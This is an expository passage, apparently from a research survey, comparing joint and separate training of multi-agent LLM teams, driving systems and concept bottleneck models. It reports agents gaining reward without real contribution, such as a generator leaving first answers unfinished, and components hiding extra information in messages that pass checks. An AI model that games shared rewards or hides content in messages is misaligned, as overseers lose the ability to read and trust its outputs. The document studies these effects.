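The method must score each answer as soon as an agent writes it, so a reward that arrives only at the end is not enough. Zhao and colleagues add a team reward to a local reward for each role. For a coder and a tester, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is the pass rate of its own code, and the tester's is how often a known correct program passes its tests. A test that accepts every program would also earn the tester the full local reward, so only the team reward discourages useless tests.

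Local rewards make credit assignment easier because they specify what each role should output. This also constrains what the outputs passed between roles can mean. AT-GRPO's local rewards impose this constraint, so its results are weaker evidence about training on the final result alone.

### Results against single-agent training

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows percent accuracy for the larger size. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, Plan-Path is a route-finding task on a grid, LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and AIME25 is a mathematics contest.

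| System | Sudoku | Sokoban | Plan-Path | LiveCodeBench | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GRPO | 54.0 | 14.0 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Team, untrained | 72.0 | 16.0 | 71.0 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| Team, ordinary GRPO | 99.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 24.2 | 26.7 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, shared weights | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 30.3 | 35.2 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, separate weights | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 33.1 | 40.0 |

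Joint training accounts for only part of the large gains over a single agent on the first three tasks. In those tasks, one member of the team can write and run code, such as a search algorithm, while the other checks the output and acts. The single agent cannot run code. Even without training, the 8-billion-parameter team beat the trained single agent on all three tasks.

Training mattered more for the smaller models. On Plan-Path, the untrained team of 1.7-billion-parameter models reached only 10%, even with the tool. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 82%, and AT-GRPO with separate weights raised it to 97%. Training each agent alone and then connecting them gave 16%.

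AT-GRPO's advantage over ordinary GRPO also varies by task. With the larger models, ordinary GRPO nearly solved Sudoku and Plan-Path, so regrouping made the most difference on Sokoban. On code and mathematics, ordinary GRPO often made the team worse. Accuracy on CodeContests, another set of programming problems, was 17.6% before training, 10.3% after ordinary GRPO and 18.1% after AT-GRPO.

### MAGRPO and centralised critics

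Liu and colleagues' method, MAGRPO (multi-agent GRPO), is simpler. It samples a group of joint runs, subtracts the group's average total reward from each run's total, and uses the result to update every agent. It omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, its clipping, and its penalty for drifting from the original model.

Many older methods for training teams use a *centralised critic*, a learned model that predicts the team's reward from information about all the agents. The critic runs only during training, so each agent still acts on its own observations afterwards. Given the hopeless draft, a good critic would predict a low score, so the failure would not count against the coder's revision. But Liu and colleagues argue that such critics scale poorly to language, where agents can receive and write an enormous range of texts. MAGRPO instead uses the group average, which does not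 account for how hard a situation is.

In a writing experiment, two 1.7-billion-parameter models summarised Reddit posts, one briefly and one at length. Joint training raised their reward from 23.2% to 94.5% of the maximum, and they wrote about three times as fast as a single 4-billion-parameter model. But the reward measured only the lengths of the summaries, their shared vocabulary and their use of transition words, not their accuracy.

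In the coding experiment, one 3-billion-parameter model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, without seeing each other's work. On problems chosen because they split naturally into parts, the pair passed 40.1% of tests before training, 71.2% after joint training, and 75.0% when the trained models could also revise their code after seeing error reports. A fine-tuned single model with 7 billion parameters passed 66.7%. On the standard HumanEval problems, some of which are too simple to divide, the jointly trained pair passed 61.6% without revision, below the fine-tuned single model's 65.6%.

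The reward includes a bonus when the main function uses the helper, but it does not specify how to divide the work. In some solutions, the helper contained the core logic and the main function added a backup in case the helper failed. In others, the main function divided the problem and gave part of it to the helper.

### MAPoRL's rewards for discussion

*MAPoRL2* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents MAPoRL, which trains models to debate. Each model answers a question, reads the other models' answers, and answers again. A separate verifier model estimates the probability that each answer is correct.

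A model's reward combines the verifier's score for its current answer with the average score of all the models' later answers. Suppose three models debate for two turns and the method gives both turns equal weight. If one model's first answer scores 0.2 and the group averages 0.9 in the second turn, the model's reward for its first answer is (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55. If the group averages only 0.3, the reward is 0.25. A flawed first answer can thus earn credit if it helps the group. But a model that contributed nothing receives the same credit for the group's later success, so the method only partly solves credit assignment.

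Park and colleagues also add bonuses for discussion that corrects or persuades, and penalties when collaboration fails. They use a multi-agent form of PPO, which learns to predict future rewards from the debate so far. Every model in a debate reads every answer, so this history already contains most of what a centralised critic would need.

They use a simplified game to explain why the models should learn together. In the two-turn version, collaborating pays R_col at first and working independently pays more, R_ind, but enough collaboration earns both players a larger reward, R_syn. If the partner's behaviour is fixed and it collaborates with probability π, collaborating is worthwhile only when

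(R_syn − R_ind) · π ≥ R_ind − R_col.

With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 for R_syn, R_ind and R_col, a model learns to work alone unless its partner collaborates at least half the time. In simulations of longer games, an agent trained against a fixed partner mostly avoided collaborating even when the partner collaborated 50% to 70% of the time. Two agents that learned together collaborated much more. The simulations did not involve language models, so they show how joint training could help but not how much it helps in practice.

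Zhao and colleagues' comparison suggests that a team's design can matter as much as its training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they report scores of 65.0% for a single untrained model and 81.0% for MAPoRL with models of the same kind. Their own team, in which one agent can run code, scored 84.4% without training and 88.7% with AT-GRPO.

### A high reward with one agent mostly waiting

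A shared reward can also rise without much cooperation. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (August 2026), Mao and Perrault trained small language models to play cooperative games. At each decision, a model chose from a short list of feasible actions, such as picking up an onion, and ordinary code carried out the choice. Each agent had its own *LoRA adapter*, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen language model. Training used a version of MAGRPO with one team reward.

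In one kitchen from the game Overcooked, two cooks each had everything they needed to make soup alone. Training raised the team's average from 0.2 deliveries to 6.8. One cook spent about 69% of its choices loading onions and also handled the later steps, while the other chose to wait about 72% of the time. Neither passed the other anything. When the researchers ran each cook alone, one delivered four soups and the other delivered two, so both had learned the whole task. The pair delivered more than either cook alone, so the cook that mostly waited may have contributed, but the rising reward did not show how unequal the work was.

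The same method taught two cooks to cooperate in a kitchen where neither could make soup alone. The team went from no deliveries to an average of 7.57, while each cook delivered nothing on its own. Joint training therefore made the components depend on each other when the task required it.

In Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard, and apples grow only if some agents keep the river clean. Three agents became eaters, three became cleaners, and the last barely moved, although nobody assigned these roles. The cleaners collected no apples but received the same reward as the eaters, so a shared reward can support useful work that brings no direct reward.

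The average reward can also understate a change in behaviour. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing on a patch once the agents have picked it bare. Training raised the harvest only moderately, from about 77 apples to 98. But with trained agents, about 2.5 of the 6 patches survived to the end, whereas the untrained agents had picked all six bare about halfway through.

The improvement in reward held across four language models, with five training runs for each, but Mao and Perrault checked the division of labour in only one run. They conclude that developers need to measure both the team's reward and what each agent does. Running each agent alone is an easy way to start.

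### Workflow, model size and shared weights

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026), first released in May and revised in November, compares joint training across three arrangements:

- **Generator and evaluator:** one role writes an answer and the other accepts it or asks for a revision.
- **Voting:** three generators answer independently and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
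- **Orchestrator and workers:** an orchestrator makes a plan, up to three workers attempt the problem, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

The researchers trained each arrangement on mathematics and on code, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Either all roles shared one adapter or each type of role had its own, which gave 36 combinations in total. Every role received the same reward for the final answer, and there were no local rewards. The program compared each output with others from the same role on the same problem but, unlike AT-GRPO, did not sample several answers at each turn.

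Training nearly always improved the workflow. On mathematics, the untrained 4-billion-parameter teams solved about half the problems, and the trained ones solved 59% to 75%. The trained teams compare less favourably with a single model trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows mathematics accuracy, in percent, at each run's best checkpoint.

| System | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
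| Single model, one answer | 31.4 | 49.9 | 66.6 |
| Single model, vote over three answers | 36.9 | 57.8 | 74.0 |
| Single model, one answer with a triple length limit | 34.6 | 56.4 | 76.3 |
| Single-trained model in every orchestrator–workers role | 37.7 | 58.5 | 76.1 |
| Generator–evaluator, separate weights | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 |
| Generator–evaluator, shared weights | 29.5 | 50.5 | 65.8 |
| Voting, separate weights | 28.5 | 50.9 | 68.1 |
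| Voting, shared weights | 28.3 | 46.5 | 59.4 |
| Orchestrator–workers, separate weights | 36.0 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| Orchestrator–workers, shared weights | 31.6 | 52.3 | 69.6 |

Most teams with separate weights beat one answer from the single model. But the teams generated more text, and much of their advantage disappeared when the single model was given more attempts or a longer answer. Every jointly trained voting team did worse than a simple vote over three answers from the single model, and every orchestrator–workers team did worse than the same workflow with a model trained alone in all the roles.

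The generator–evaluator team with separate weights did best, but its 4-billion-parameter version still scored slightly lower than a single model with a longer answer limit. On code, too, none of the jointly trained 4-billion-parameter teams beat the same workflow run with copies of the model trained alone.

The generator–evaluator results also show the credit problem. Near the best checkpoint of the 4-billion-parameter team with separate weights, only 40% of the generator's first attempts were correct, compared with 64% for the single-trained model. The length limit cut off 60% of the generator's first attempts. Yet the workflow solved 75% of problems, because the generator could continue on a later attempt. As a result, 36% of all first attempts were wrong but received the full reward. This gave the generator little incentive to finish its first answer, and it did so less often as training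 continued.

### Late declines and unequal gradients

Five of the nine mathematics teams with separate weights became significantly worse after their best checkpoint. The 4-billion-parameter voting team fell from 68.1% at step 100 to 54.9% at step 215. All the single-model runs ended close to their best scores. Only one team with shared weights declined significantly, from 69.6% to 67.0%, but most of the shared-weight runs ended too soon after their peak for a fair comparison.

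The decline happened partly because the program updated the generators more often than the aggregator. The three generators in a voting team share one adapter, which therefore receives three times as much data as the aggregator's. The program divided the data into batches of fixed size, so the generators' adapter took three optimisation steps for each step the aggregator's took. When the researchers combined the generators' data into a single step, the decline did not appear during the run. They think this only delayed the problem.

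Another weakness of teams with shared weights is that one role can account for more than its share of the gradient. The paper's November revision measured each role's gradient directly and found that short outputs receive disproportionate weight, whereas the first version had attributed the imbalance to roles with long outputs. The program averages the loss over the tokens in each output and then over outputs, so every output counts equally regardless of length. In one voting run, an aggregator's typical output was 126 tokens long and a generator's was about 2,170, so each of the aggregator's tokens had about 17 times the weight.

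The researchers tested this by retraining the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team with more weight on the roles that write longer outputs. The shared model improved faster, reaching 90% of a common benchmark gain at step 136 instead of 281. At the runs' best checkpoints, the change also closed 43% of the gap in generator accuracy between shared and separate weights. But the reweighted team later declined too, and more of its generators' answers hit the length limit.

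Each combination ran only once, so small differences between results may be noise. The evidence for the late declines is stronger, because they recur across workflows and sizes and because the researchers tested one of their causes directly.

### One model in several roles or separate models

Neither shared nor separate weights are always better. In the nine mathematics comparisons, separate weights reached the higher peak eight times, but shared weights led in five at the last step both runs reached. Among Zhao and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter teams, separate weights did better on LiveCodeBench (24.0% against 20.9%), while shared weights did better on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems (39.6% against 35.2%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that writing code and writing tests are distinct skills, while both roles in their mathematics team have to reason, so each can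 learn from the other's data.

Sharing weights can fail almost completely when agents with similar prompts have to behave differently. In Mao and Perrault's version of Cleanup, seven agents with separate adapters collected 93 apples on average. With one shared adapter, they collected 0.1, because they tended to all clean or all eat at the same time.

Roles that share weights still count as components if they have distinct inputs and outputs. Engineers can test each role's outputs separately, but they can't retrain, freeze or replace only one role. An update that improves the aggregator also changes the generators.

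With separate adapters, developers can retrain one role without changing the others, or replace its adapter. The three generators in a voting team share an adapter, so they are better described as three copies of one component. Separate adapters do not ensure that the system will still work after a replacement, or that each component does what its name suggests. For example, the two Overcooked cooks had separate adapters, but each had learned the whole job.

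All these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Mao and Perrault point out that joint reinforcement learning multiplies the computation by the number of agents, and the runs in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* took about 235 machine-days in total. Developers of larger systems can avoid much of this computation by training only the coordinator and keeping the sub-agents frozen, as the Chinese lab Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5.

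## What joint training gains and costs compared with separate training

The trade-offs between joint and separate training are similar in retrieval, driving and teams of language models. Joint training lets components adapt to one another and needs labels only for the final result. Separate training gives each component a clearer signal and lets developers change one without retraining the rest.

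### Compounding errors

Suppose a system has three stages that are each right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and no stage can correct an earlier one, the system is right 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. The independence assumption has a limited effect on this figure, which would be 85% if no two stages ever failed on the same input and 95% if all three failed on exactly the same inputs.

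Learning to correct earlier stages' mistakes can matter more. A stage trained only on correct inputs tends to pass on its predecessor's mistakes, whereas joint training exposes it to them constantly. If the last stage learned to recover from half of the earlier stages' failures, it could use 95% of its inputs instead of 90%, and the system would be right about 90% of the time. Sequential training can provide some of this benefit, because the later stage learns from the frozen earlier stage's real outputs.

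Joint training also changes which errors the early stages make. In a self-driving system, a detector may score worse on its own test and still make the system safer, if its errors matter less for driving. Multiplying the stages' separate accuracies then no longer predicts how well the system works.

### Information lost at the interface

A hand-designed interface limits the information that later components receive. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". If the components exchange learned vectors instead, joint training can adjust their contents to suit the final task.

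In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), who work at the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. *Bias* is the error that remains because a design cannot represent everything that matters. *Variance* is the error that comes from fitting the particular training examples too closely. Giving the planner a list of objects adds bias because the list leaves things out, but it reduces variance because the planner's input is much smaller. A network that goes straight from camera images to steering has less bias and more variance, so it needs more data.

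On this account, the better design depends partly on how much data the developers have. But the contrast between end-to-end and modular systems is not absolute. A car's onboard computer limits the size of any network, which adds bias to end-to-end systems too, and a modular system can include a component that bypasses the object list.

Even where joint and separate training are about equally accurate, as in Lawton and colleagues' experiments, joint training saves the work of labelling intermediate results.

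### A weaker signal for each component

A score for the final result may contain very little information about an individual component's work. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah demonstrated this in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) with sets of small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The system had to classify each set by whether its number of downward lines was even or odd. One network scored each image, and a second combined the scores.

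When the training program also had a label for each line's slope, the system learned the task within 2,500 steps. With only the final answer as a label, it succeeded for sets of one or two images but made no progress on sets of three, even after 20,000 steps.

Suppose the untrained network classifies each slope correctly 55% of the time. It can learn about the first line from the final answer only if it can tell whether the other two slope the same way. It gets that right only 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time, so the feedback is almost pure noise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of the task, that the useful information in the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of images. The task is an extreme case because a single error always reverses the answer. In most systems, improving one component helps somewhat even while the others are poor.

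Longer chains can also require more data. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, study a learner that must reproduce a rule applied T times in a row, where the last output is the answer. The number of examples needed can grow in proportion to T if the learner sees only final answers, but grows at most with the logarithm of T if it sees every step. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that the number need not grow with T when every step is visible. With final answers only, almost any growth rate between constant and proportional to T is possible, depending on the set of rules. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) notes that learning from final answers can also be computationally hard even when learning a single step is easy.

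These results assume that the same rule applies at every step, as when one language model writes a long answer. Joshi and colleagues point out that if each step has its own rule, as in a chain of different components, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to T even when every step is visible.

In reinforcement learning, the training program has access to the intermediate steps but lacks a score for each one. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that in this setting, if the data cover the situations the trained system will encounter, learning from outcome rewards requires more data than learning from step-by-step rewards by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can be large. In their bound for estimating step rewards from total rewards, doubling the number of steps multiplies the required runs by eight.

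Step-by-step labels have nevertheless helped in practice. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a model trained on judgements of each step chose better among 500 solutions to a mathematics problem than models trained on judgements of whole solutions. The advantage held for every amount of training data tested. Jia and colleagues suggest that such gaps reflect the training methods rather than a lack of information in the outcomes.

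### The data needed for very safe systems

The best-known theoretical case for intermediate labels is *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), which begins with testing. A system that fails with probability 2ε fails on average once every 1/(2ε) examples, so developers need on the order of 1/ε examples to tell it from one that fails with probability ε. At one failure per billion examples, checking the system takes hundreds of millions of examples, and training it is likely to take far more.

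Known intermediate steps can reduce this number. Suppose an accident happens only if several things go wrong together, such as the camera missing a vehicle, the radar missing it too, and the vehicle being in a dangerous position. If z_1, …, z_T are these events, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that

P(accident) ≤ c^T · P(z_1) · … · P(z_T),

where c limits how much more likely each event becomes once the earlier ones have happened. With three events of probability one in a million each and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, about 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurs would establish this bound with 95% confidence. Testing for the accident directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples.

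Most of the saving comes from the assumption about c. If the camera and radar each miss one vehicle in a million independently, both miss the same vehicle once in 10¹² cases. If just 1% of the camera's misses are also radar misses, the joint miss rate is 10,000 times higher. To measure this overlap, developers have to observe joint failures, the rare events the method was meant to avoid counting.

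The argument also assumes that the system almost never fails when every sub-module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example of such a failure is a sudden tire explosion. But sub-module tests may not cover more ordinary failures. In Seyam and colleagues' simulated crashes, the system had nearly always detected the other vehicle, so a test of detection alone would have missed most of the problem.

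Later practice supports the value of intermediate labels more clearly than the value of training components separately. In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz themselves described how an end-to-end network could have a second output that learns to report surrounding objects. Tractors appear at the roadside far more often than directly in front of the car. Labelling the roadside tractors teaches the network to recognise them, even when the tractors don't affect how the car should drive.

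General Motors similarly combines the two approaches. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a jointly trained driving system whose path generator receives both learned vectors and readable objects. Object labels can reduce the data needed to train such a system, but the 2016 bound may not apply, because it assumes that the planner acts on the detections. A planner that also receives learned vectors may not act on them.

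Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, gave another reason why rare cases take so long to learn. Common driving situations often have several acceptable responses, but each recording shows only one, so the gradient stays noisy even after the network has learned those situations. In their simplified network, the signal from a case with probability p grows with p·T over T training steps, while the noise grows with √T. A case that is ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to learn. Object labels avoid much of this ambiguity, because the correct label for a tractor doesn't depend on which way the driver goes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that end-to-end learning can still work. None of the driving experiments described above measured how much data joint and separate training need to reach the same failure rate, so they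 don't test the predicted exponential gap.

### When components hold each other back

Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, argued that components can prevent one another from learning at all. His simplest component has 94 weights and only needs to pass one of ten symbols through four hidden units and reproduce it. One such component learns easily. When he stacked several and trained them together from random weights, each extra component multiplied the training effort by about ten. With five components, eight of ten runs had not solved the task after a billion gradient computations.

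He then stacked the same components on top of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. On its own, the network classified about 99.3% of digits correctly. With four components on top, no part of the system learned, even when the network started with well-tuned filters.

In the last experiment, a simulated robot had to plan five moves across a small grid. One component learned to predict the effect of each move, and another learned to choose moves using those predictions. Each learned reliably when the other already worked, but when trained together they succeeded in only 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot settled into turning in place, which avoided penalties but kept it from exploring the rest of the grid. Glasmachers' remedy was to train the predictor first, on random moves, and then the chooser.

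He presents the work as a position paper, says its central claim "necessarily remains unproven", and calls the examples somewhat contrived. The breakdown has not proved general, since developers now train far deeper networks end-to-end, helped by shortcut connections that carry the gradient past intermediate layers.

His advice about the order of training has held up better. REALM's retriever first learned a simpler task, UniAD's tracking and mapping parts were trained before its planner, and teams of language models start from models that can already write. In each case, joint training adjusts components that already work reasonably well.

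### Debugging and retraining

Joint training makes faults harder to trace if the components' outputs have no known meaning, or if a later component has learned to compensate for an earlier one's errors. In the second case, fixing the earlier component may make the whole system worse.

Faults can also move from the program to the training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of Tesla, which had to remove recordings of human drivers rolling through stop signs so that its network would not imitate them. They argue that engineers have better methods for finding errors in a program than in the code that selects training data.

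Each round of joint training also needs more memory. *Putting An End to End-to-End* (2019) points out that standard backpropagation has to keep the whole system's intermediate results in memory and offers no exact way to train the parts at different times. With separate training, each component can have its own schedule and data. According to Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mobileye can train perception on real recordings but relies heavily on simulation for planning, which needs far more data.

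### Whether joint training wins by default

In Ought's 2022 post, Stuhlmüller and Byun claim that end-to-end training can almost always improve any one metric. A simple argument for this is that joint training can start from the separately trained weights, so the best jointly trained system cannot score lower than the separate one on the training data. But training may not find the best weights, and a higher training score may not carry over to new data.

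The argument for joint training also assumes that developers can measure outcomes. Stuhlmüller and Byun note that outcomes are slow or impossible to collect for tasks such as forecasting decades ahead or judging policies. For these tasks, developers may have to train each step on whether it is sensible.

Responding to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) accepts that advanced AI may have modules, but expects systems whose modules and interfaces people must specify, or even understand, to be "very uncompetitive" with systems that learn their own. His main reason is that people do not know how the best cognitive structures work. He also doubts that many complex tasks divide cleanly. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. Drexler, by contrast,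 argues that broad capability involves many tasks with different inputs and outputs, so no single end-to-end objective covers them all.

Current driving systems do not settle the disagreement. Ngo's claim is about systems that have to rely on interfaces people understand. Waymo's system is competitive and produces a readable list of objects, but its planner also receives learned vectors, so it does not have to rely on the list alone.

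If joint training usually improves the metric, something other than the metric has to preserve the components' separate roles. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest that one part of the system could review each proposed change and reject any that blurred a component's role, even if it improved the results. Ivan Vendrov, in a comment on the post, asks why the people maintaining the system would add such a rule when they "would face strong pressure to optimize end-to-end for the outcome metric". Another commenter replies that maintainers also have reason to worry about how a system trained only on outcomes will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

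Vendrov also doubts that systems with many designed steps are easier to make safe. He thinks he could predict the failures of a network trained for a known outcome better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of code. If so, people's limited time may be better spent specifying the outcome.

### What a shared component saves

Vendrov thinks lower cost is a better argument for modular systems. A company building a robotic arm could train one network to turn images into movements, or it could connect a general vision network to a general action network through a common description of objects. Many products could use the general networks, so the cost of training them would be spread across those products.

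Suppose a company makes five robots. Training a vision component costs 100 units, training a controller for one robot costs 10, and adapting a copy of the vision component jointly with one controller costs another 20.

| Arrangement | One robot | Five robots | Upgrading vision in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared, frozen vision component | 110 | 150 | 100, or 150 if the controllers need retraining |
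| Joint training from scratch for each robot | 110 | 550 | 550 |
| Joint fine-tuning of copies of one vision component | 130 | 250 | 250 |

For five robots, sharing costs 400 units less than training each system from scratch. But a company that already has a good vision component would probably fine-tune it, in which case sharing saves only 100 units, or 20 per robot. Joint fine-tuning is worth the extra cost if it adds more than 20 units of value to each robot. Vendrov is unsure whether fine-tuned models should count as process-based or outcome-based for safety.

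Running costs can also reverse the result, and Vendrov limits his argument to cases where training costs more than use. Suppose fine-tuning lets the company shrink each copy, which saves 0.1 units per million uses. The savings then cover the extra 20 units once each robot's system has been used 200 million times.

The shared component saves more at the next upgrade, which takes 100 units instead of 250 if the old controllers work with the new component. This depends on whether the description of objects still means the same thing.

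Companies can also reuse a whole jointly trained system. Agarwal describes GM's plan to base all its driving products, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, on one such system. Waymo has similarly moved to fewer, larger models. Ngo expects the same pressure to combine AI services in general, because if many of them need similar abilities, one system may be cheaper than separate ones.

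## What happens to the meaning of messages between components

Joint training on only the final result does not guarantee that messages between components keep their meaning, and one line of algebra shows why.

### The recoding argument

Suppose an upstream component f turns an input into a message, and a downstream component g turns the message into the output. The whole system computes g∘f, meaning f first and then g. Let T be any recoding of the message that has an inverse T⁻¹, such as doubling every number or swapping two words. If the upstream component sends recoded messages and the downstream component decodes them, the system computes

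(g ∘ T⁻¹) ∘ (T ∘ f) = g ∘ f.

The two systems' outputs match on every input, so a loss or reward that depends only on the output gives both the same score and cannot favour the intended message.

Suppose a system has to learn y = 2x. The upstream component sends z = ax, the downstream component computes y = bz, and the developers intend z to equal x. One training run learns a = 1 and b = 2, and another learns a = 2 and b = 1. Both systems compute y = 2x exactly, but only the first sends z = x as intended. Connecting the first run's upstream component to the second run's downstream component gives y = x, and the opposite pairing gives y = 4x.

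The same can happen with words. If a navigator model writes "left" for a right turn, and a driver model has learned to turn right when it reads "left", the car still reaches its destination.

### What limits recoding

The argument shows that a message's meaning can change without worsening the final score, but it does not show that the meaning will change. The result depends heavily on where training starts. In the example, suppose the loss is ½(abx − 2x)² and each training step is small. Each step then changes a² and b² by the same amount. A system that starts at a = 1 and b = 1.9 ends at about a = 1.04 and b = 1.92, while one that starts at a = 1.9 and b = 1 ends at about a = 1.92 and b = 1.04. Components that already use roughly the intended message therefore tend to keep it.

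Language models start with a shared knowledge of English, so if only the navigator swapped "left" and "right", the car would take wrong turns. Gradual training would therefore have to make the driving worse before it could reach a code in which both components swap the words.

A fixed vocabulary also rules out some recodings. A component that can send only "left" or "right" can swap the two words but cannot double them as it could a number. A neighbour that never adapts restricts recoding further. For example, a model that writes queries for BM25, a word-matching formula, has to use words that appear in the documents because BM25 cannot learn a private code.

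Each additional use of a message further limits how it can be encoded. If z also goes to a frozen component that adds 3, and the result must be x + 3, only a = 1 works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar result for models used in planning. The set of models that fit equally well shrinks as they have to predict correctly for more policies and more ways of valuing states, until, in the limit, only the true model of the environment remains.

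Developers can also score the message itself. Adding (z − x)² to the loss in the example makes a = 1 and b = 2 the only perfect solution. This prevents recoding, but a message can pass such a check and still contain more information than it should.

### Four kinds of change

Joint training can change a message in at least four ways. The table illustrates them with a self-driving car whose perception component sends the planner a list of pedestrians and their distances in metres.

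| Change | Example | Does the list still match its description? |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding | Every distance is in feet, and the planner has learned to read it that way | No, but a conversion rule restores the meaning |
| Hidden content | Distances are correct to the nearest metre, but the decimals encode whether the road is wet | Yes |
| Loss of content | The list leaves out some pedestrians, because the planner gets the information elsewhere or does not use it | No, and nothing in the list can restore it |
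| Harmless specialisation | Distances are most precise for pedestrians near the car's path, and accurate enough for the rest | Yes |

Comparing the component's list with labelled pedestrians would reveal recoding and loss of content, but not hidden content, because every entry would look correct. To find hidden content, engineers have to test whether the planner does better with the component's list than with a list of the true values.

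### MuZero's internal states

MuZero, Ought's game-playing example, performs well even though nothing defines what the messages between its components mean. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three functions. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and an immediate reward. The third turns a hidden state into a policy (which moves look promising) and a value (who is likely to win).

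Training runs the model forward through five moves and minimises

L = Σ_k [reward error + value error + policy error] + c‖θ‖²,

where k counts the steps and the last term keeps the weights θ small. No term compares a hidden state with the real position, so the states can omit anything about the board that does not help to predict these three quantities.

MuZero still matched AlphaZero, an earlier program with the rules built in, at chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, it set new records for both mean and median score and beat the previous best system on 42.

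*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model evaluates policies less accurately when they differ from those encountered in training. MuZero's search partly compensates by favouring moves that its own policy recommends, for which the model is more accurate.

Hidden states can be made readable, however. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes versions of MuZero trained with a decoder, an extra network that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. With the decoder, MuZero was rated 1,089 on a small Go board and 1,049 at Gomoku, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary version in both games. Results on three Atari games were mixed.

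### Hidden content in concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "bone spurs present", and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways of training such models. The joint version minimises

L = L_answer + λ · L_concepts,

where λ sets the weight on getting the concepts right. Unlike MuZero, it therefore has a separate loss on the message.

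The team used two datasets. One has 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten features that radiologists use to grade arthritis. The other has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee columns give the root mean square error, a typical distance from the correct grade or feature score, and the bird columns give the percentage of wrong predictions.

| Training | Arthritis grade | Knee concepts | Bird species (%) | Bird concepts (%) |
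|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |

The jointly trained model identified birds better than models trained by the other methods and predicted the concepts about as accurately, so by the usual check the messages had kept their meaning.

But these concepts are continuous scores, so they can carry more than a yes or no. Suppose a score above 0.5 means "yes". A component could send 0.9 for "yes" when some second fact is true and 0.7 when it is false, and likewise 0.3 and 0.1 for "no". Every score would be on the correct side of 0.5, yet the next component could recover both facts from the score.

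In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found signs of such content in the X-ray models. They let each model use only one of the ten concepts and compared it with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. A message that contained only the concept should not have done much better than the true value, but the jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the true values. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.44 with joint training, 0.75 with sequential training, 0.79 with independent training and 0.80 with the true value.

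In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built an artificial task in which they knew exactly what information the concepts lacked. The system has to tell whether at least two of three independent numbers are positive, but the bottleneck has concepts for only the first two. When those two have the same sign, they determine the answer, but when their signs differ, the answer depends on the third number.

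The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a system gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A predictor given the true signs of the first two numbers reached 0.875, the best possible with that information. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have contained information about the third number. Each score alone predicted the third number's sign with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

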